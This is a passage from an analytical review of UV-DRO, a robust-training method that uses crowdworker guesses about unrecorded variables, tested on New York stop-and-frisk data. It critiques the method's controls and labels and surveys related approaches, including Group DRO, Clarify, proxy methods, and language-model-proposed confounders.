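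Srivastava and colleagues did not expect anyone to name the borough, and Proposition 2 suggests that workers did not need to. They point out that many workers identified social factors such as racism, while others picked out the observations that mattered for the arrest. They also suggest that such answers could help people understand a model by drawing attention to variables that may cause spurious correlations.

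To check whether the annotations carried information about location, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the borough of each stop. The model was right 61.3% of the time using only the observed features, and 64.8% of the time when it also used the words of the annotations. The researchers took this to confirm that the annotations provide more information about location than the features do.

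However, accuracy rose further, to 65.9%, when the model received the arrest label in place of the annotations, along with the features. The workers knew the outcome when they wrote their answers, so the annotations may have helped only because they reveal whether the police made an arrest. To rule this out, one would have to check whether the annotations still improve predictions when the model already has both the features and the label. The paper does not report that comparison.

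The same doubt applies to the individual words. "Discrimination", "homeless", "unrelated" and "cleared" were associated with Brooklyn, while "gang", "armed" and "weapon" were associated with Manhattan. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the first group as being about race, police judgement and individual circumstances, and the second as being about violent crime. But a worker might also write "cleared" about someone the police let go and "armed" about someone they arrested.

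The shuffling test doesn't show whether the workers' knowledge of the world helped UV-DRO, because moving an annotation to another stop breaks its link with both the label and the borough. A better control would replace each annotation with only its stop's label, "arrested" or "not arrested". If UV-DRO gained as much from those labels, the workers' knowledge would have added nothing.

Race and gender raise a similar problem. The workers saw both, but the appendix lists only the officers' observations among the model's inputs. An answer that mentions racism probably reveals something about the race of the person stopped, so some of the 1.5-point gain may come from race and gender. The police had already recorded both, so the researchers could have used them as the unmeasured variable without paying anyone to guess. The paper doesn't include that comparison.

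### What an arrest measures

The paper describes the task as detecting false positives, meaning stops that do not lead to an arrest. But an arrest is an officer's decision and a poor measure of whether the stop was justified or the person had done anything wrong. Another 6% of stops ended in a summons, an order to answer a charge, and these also count as false positives. Scheindlin found that when officers took any action after a stop between 2004 and 2009, Black people were 30% more likely than white people to be arrested rather than given a summons for the same suspected crime. Two people suspected of the same crime can therefore have different labels because of their race.

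The features also have problems. Scheindlin criticized the form for recording only the officer's version of events and for using vague categories. Officers ticked "furtive movements" on about 42% of forms and "high crime area" on about 55%. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, notes that being in a high-crime area lowers the bar for reasonable suspicion. The same behaviour can therefore justify a stop in one neighbourhood but not in another.

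This matters for UV-DRO because the relation between label and features may still vary after accounting for borough. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) attributes part of the racial imbalance in the records to differences in how precincts patrolled and carried out the policy. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026), which uses 723,553 of these stops to test for discrimination, allows for such differences by estimating risk separately for each race within each precinct. Policing also changed over time. NYCLU reports about 161,000 stops in 2003, 686,000 in 2011 and 46,000 in 2014. The researchers pooled all these years, so their experiment tests a change of place but not of period.

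The guesses about racism are harder to judge because nothing in the record could confirm that the person who reported the Black man was racist. But UV-DRO uses the guesses only to decide which stops are similar. If workers suspect racism in many stops and the model does badly on them, training can give those stops more weight as a group. This could be useful because Scheindlin found that police were more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people even after accounting for other relevant factors, and officers are unlikely to mention prejudice on the forms they fill in.

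However, the grouping depends on what the workers believe. Workers who trusted the police might attribute the same stop to a mistaken description, and UV-DRO would then treat it as similar to a different set of stops. The paper does not describe the workers' backgrounds or how well they knew New York, or test whether different workers would have produced a different model.

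## What has later research made of the idea?

UV-DRO keeps the same images or police stops and attaches one more variable to each, but two later papers describe it as a way of adding data. One of them, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, classifies it as data augmentation, a category for methods that rotate, crop or otherwise alter training examples to make a dataset more varied. The survey's one-sentence description of the method is accurate, but the category fits loosely. The confusion may come from the original paper, which uses the word "augment" for attaching the variable.

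Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, write that UV-DRO assumes full information about the type of spurious correlation on every example and adds samples to remove the correlation. But UV-DRO adds no samples, and only the oracle runs used full information. Srivastava and colleagues did not tell the workers which variables were possible, although their question about the digits revealed that the variable was a transformation. Le and colleagues are still right about the cost, because someone has to annotate every training example. Much of the other research on the problem has been a search for a cheaper or more reliable source of the missing knowledge.

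### Rewritten texts, group labels and a model's own mistakes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had already used crowdworkers in 2019, but to write new examples by revising texts to fit a different label. A worker might turn a favourable film review into an unfavourable one by changing "gripping" to "dull" and leaving the rest alone. The unchanged words then occur with both labels, so they don't help a model predict the label. Srivastava and colleagues call this approach complementary to theirs, since it improves the use of variables that are in the data. It would not help with smoking, because a patient's record doesn't mention smoking and so gives workers nothing to revise.

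Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires the missing variable itself. Each training example carries a group label that combines the answer with the suspected spurious feature, and training minimizes the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;(x,y)) \mid \text{group } g]$$

In Waterbirds, a standard test made of bird photographs, the four groups are land birds and water birds, each on land and on water. The adversary can choose only among these four, so it cannot collect the model's scattered mistakes into a group of their own. But because the label is part of the group, the adversary could choose a population made up only of smokers with heart disease. UV-DRO rules this out by keeping sick and healthy smokers with the same features in their usual proportions.

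Just Train Twice (2021) needs no group labels during training. It trains a first model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, which stand in for the neglected groups. This takes little extra work, but mislabelled examples also count as errors, so they get extra weight too. The method also depends on the first model making errors. Le and colleagues point out that a large network may fit its training data perfectly, which leaves no errors to reweight unless the developers stop training early.

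### One sentence instead of thousands

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reduces the human contribution to a short phrase. A user compares images the model got right with images it got wrong, all from one class, and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___". CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, then splits the training images of that class into those that fit the phrase and those that don't. Retraining minimizes the larger of the two groups' average losses.

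In the researchers' study, 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets. The paper reports that the participants' phrases raised worst-group accuracy by 17.1% on average. Its results for Waterbirds and CelebA (celebrity photographs, sorted here by whether the person is blond) show that the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
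|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| ERM with balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean of the participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Clarify improved worst-group accuracy over the better of the two ERM models by about 6 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 12 points. These figures somewhat overstate how well the participants did, because they use whichever of each person's phrases led to the highest worst-group accuracy, which nobody can calculate without group labels.

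The researchers then wrote phrases themselves for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object. They found 31 subgroups on which a standard model did badly. For example, it failed to recognize sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised the average accuracy on these subgroups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2%, without anyone having to label the training images one by one.

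Clarify and UV-DRO draw on different human knowledge. Clarify's users describe failures that have already happened and are visible in the image. UV-DRO's workers never saw the model's predictions, and they could name things that the data did not contain. If the validation set has no former smokers, or the record doesn't identify them, a user of Clarify can't notice that the model fails on them.

### When the minority is eight examples

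All these methods become harder to use when the minority group is very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight versions had 1,000 images each, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. In one dataset of tissue samples, cancer was correlated with the colour cast of the images, which differed between two hospitals.

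The ordinary models got every training image right in seven of the nine versions, so a list of their training mistakes would have been empty. Delzer and Bender did not test Just Train Twice, but Le and colleagues expect such methods to fail in this situation. Group DRO with the true group labels raised worst-group accuracy in eight versions, by 1 to almost 49 points. It might have done better if Delzer and Bender had used it to train models from scratch instead of applying it to models they had already trained.

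Group labels are rarely available, so the researchers also tried to obtain them with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters images according to the parts that influenced the model's decision. This produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. In a dataset where the spurious feature was a watermark, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group had the right label. Choosing between models was also unreliable, because accuracy on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

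The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which had the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine versions. It alters an image until the model's prediction changes, then has a teacher judge whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. Kaushik's workers did something similar, but here a machine makes the edits and the teacher judges them. Bender is one of the method's inventors. In these tests the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so some of the method's advantage may come from that data. On one version of the tissue dataset, the method left average accuracy across groups unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%.

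UV-DRO was not part of the comparison, but eight examples would probably give it too few similar neighbours to average over.

### Proxies for a hidden variable

A designer who has unlabelled data from the new setting can do more than prepare for the worst. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, consider a hospital with labelled records and a second hospital with only the patients' features. The patients belong to hidden subgroups u, and only the sizes of the subgroups differ between the hospitals. If p describes the first hospital and q the second, the best predictor for the second is

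$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_u p(y \mid x,u)\; p(u \mid x)\; \frac{q(u)}{p(u)}$$

The last factor reweights each subgroup by how much more common it is in the new hospital. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the right-hand side can be computed without observing u if the first hospital's data include two extra variables. One is a proxy, a noisy sign of the subgroup that has no other connection to the rest of the data. For example, the region where a patient lives can be a proxy for income. The other is a "concept", such as a physician's summary, that carries the influence of the features on the label within each subgroup.

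The proof for discrete data first compares how the features and the proxy vary together, with and without a particular outcome. This gives the relation between the proxy and the subgroups, except for which subgroup is which. Their labels don't matter because the formula sums over all the subgroups. The remaining relations follow from systems of linear equations, and the second hospital's features then determine how large each subgroup is there. The proof requires the proxy and the features each to have at least as many categories as there are subgroups, and every subgroup in the second hospital to occur in the first.

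The proxy method requires a stricter assumption about the shift than UV-DRO does. Under that assumption, only the overall share of smokers can change, so the odds of smoking must rise by the same factor for thin and obese patients. In the earlier heart-disease example, smoking among thin patients rises from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81. The same factor would take obese patients from 5% to 81%, but they reach only 30%. The proxy method therefore rules out this shift, which UV-DRO allows.

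Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, remove the need to reconstruct the hidden variable. They look for a "bridge function" of the proxy and the concept. Its average over patients with the same features and concept equals those patients' expected outcome. They prove that a bridge learned in the first hospital also gives the right predictions in the second. The designer must observe the proxy in both hospitals, and either observe the concept in both or have labelled data from several hospitals. Without the concept, the guarantee for a discrete hidden variable needs at least as many source hospitals as the variable has categories. For a continuous hidden variable, no finite number is enough in general, although the method still worked in experiments with two.

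The crowdworkers' guesses from 2020 could not simply replace these proxies, because a proxy must be related to the features and the label only through the hidden variable, and the workers saw both before answering.

### Language models as a source of missing variables

Researchers can also ask language models what a dataset leaves out. Two recent studies do this to estimate causal effects, such as how much a training programme raises a person's chance of finding work. These estimates can be wrong if there is a hidden confounder, a variable missing from the data that affects both who takes the programme and who finds work.

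*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) presents ProCI, a method in which a language model proposes and explains a confounder, then estimates its value for each person from their features, treatment and outcome. The workers in the 2020 paper were also shown the outcome. The model then predicts how each person would have fared under the other treatment, and a statistical test checks whether treatment is independent of the two outcomes, given the features and the new variable. If the test fails, the model proposes another confounder. For Jobs, a dataset about a training programme, DeepSeek-R1 proposed access to childcare, criminal record and employment history.

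When the researchers asked the language model for values directly, it assigned many people the same or nearly the same value. They therefore had the model choose a probability distribution for each person and drew the value from it. Leaving out this step raised the error on held-out data from 0.0402 to 0.1599 with GPT-4o and CFR-Wass, one of the estimators. This supports the earlier worry about UV-DRO's annotations, that people asked for an explanation may all give the most likely one.

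The researchers combined ProCI with five standard estimators. The table gives the error in the programme's estimated effect on the people who took it, measured on held-out data from Jobs.

| Estimator | Alone | With GPT-4o | With DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | 0.0876 | 0.0833 | 0.0712 |
| PSM | 0.1259 | 0.1125 | 0.1292 |
| TARNet | 0.1466 | 0.3223 | 0.0656 |
| CFR-Wass | 0.1487 | 0.0402 | 0.1141 |
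| ESCFR | 0.2245 | 0.3225 | 0.1294 |

GPT-4o's confounders more than doubled the error of TARNet and made ESCFR worse, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The stopping test is also partly circular, because the same language model generates both the confounder and the unseen outcomes used to check it.

In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) summarized four published health studies for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini and asked each model for three unmeasured confounders per study. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four suggested exposure to workplace hazards and genetic susceptibility. Xiang and colleagues judged the suggestions plausible, but had no data to show whether any of these factors had biased the results. Gemini's suggestions for a study of Alzheimer's patients included other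 illnesses, several of which the study had already taken into account.

Neither study trains a predictor to withstand a shift, and a variable that matters for estimating an effect may not matter for robust prediction. Access to childcare can bias the estimated effect of a training programme even if it is equally common everywhere. For a model that predicts who will find work, it becomes a problem only if access differs between where the model is trained and where it is used. A wrong value for a confounder also directly changes the estimated effect, while a wrong guess in UV-DRO changes only which examples share their losses during training.

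### Bounding the effect instead of naming the variable

Xiang and colleagues also asked the models to calculate E-values, which measure how strong a missing variable would have to be to explain a finding away. If an exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by RR, and RR is above 1, then

$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the lung study, people who had ever smoked had 2.13 times the risk of disease of those who had never smoked, which gives an E-value of 3.69. A confounder could explain the whole association only if it were associated with both smoking and the disease by risk ratios of at least 3.69. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini matched all 11 published E-values, while DeepSeek's errors ranged from −0.01 to 0.23.

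Duchi and colleagues' extension for missing variables, described earlier, applies similar reasoning to prediction. In a simplified version, suppose that, among people with the same features, the missing variable never changes the expected loss by more than δ. Then the worst-case loss over the features and the missing variable together is at most the worst-case loss over the features alone, plus δ. This approach requires choosing δ without having to guess what the variable is, and a cautious choice can lead to the wrong model.

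A language model's benchmark score is an average, which can hide a variable of this kind. In a made-up example, 80% of the questions resemble problems from the training data and 20% do not, but the benchmark doesn't record which are which. The example omits the features for simplicity, and every bound covers subgroups that make up at least a fifth of the questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
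| Error on familiar questions | 5% | 12% |
| Error on unfamiliar questions | 30% | 12% |
| Average error | 10% | 12% |
| Bound if any fifth of the questions may become the whole test | 50% | 60% |
| Bound with δ = 20 points | 30% | 32% |
| Worst case if familiarity is recorded | 30% | 12% |

Model A has the better score and looks safer under both bounds that ignore familiarity, but it will make more than twice as many errors as model B if users mostly ask unfamiliar questions. The first bound is so pessimistic that it allows for a population made up only of the scattered questions B gets wrong. The second is exactly right for A, but it assumes B has a weakness that it doesn't have. A larger δ would make both models look worse without changing their order. To choose B, an evaluator needs at least a rough guess of whether each question is unfamiliar.
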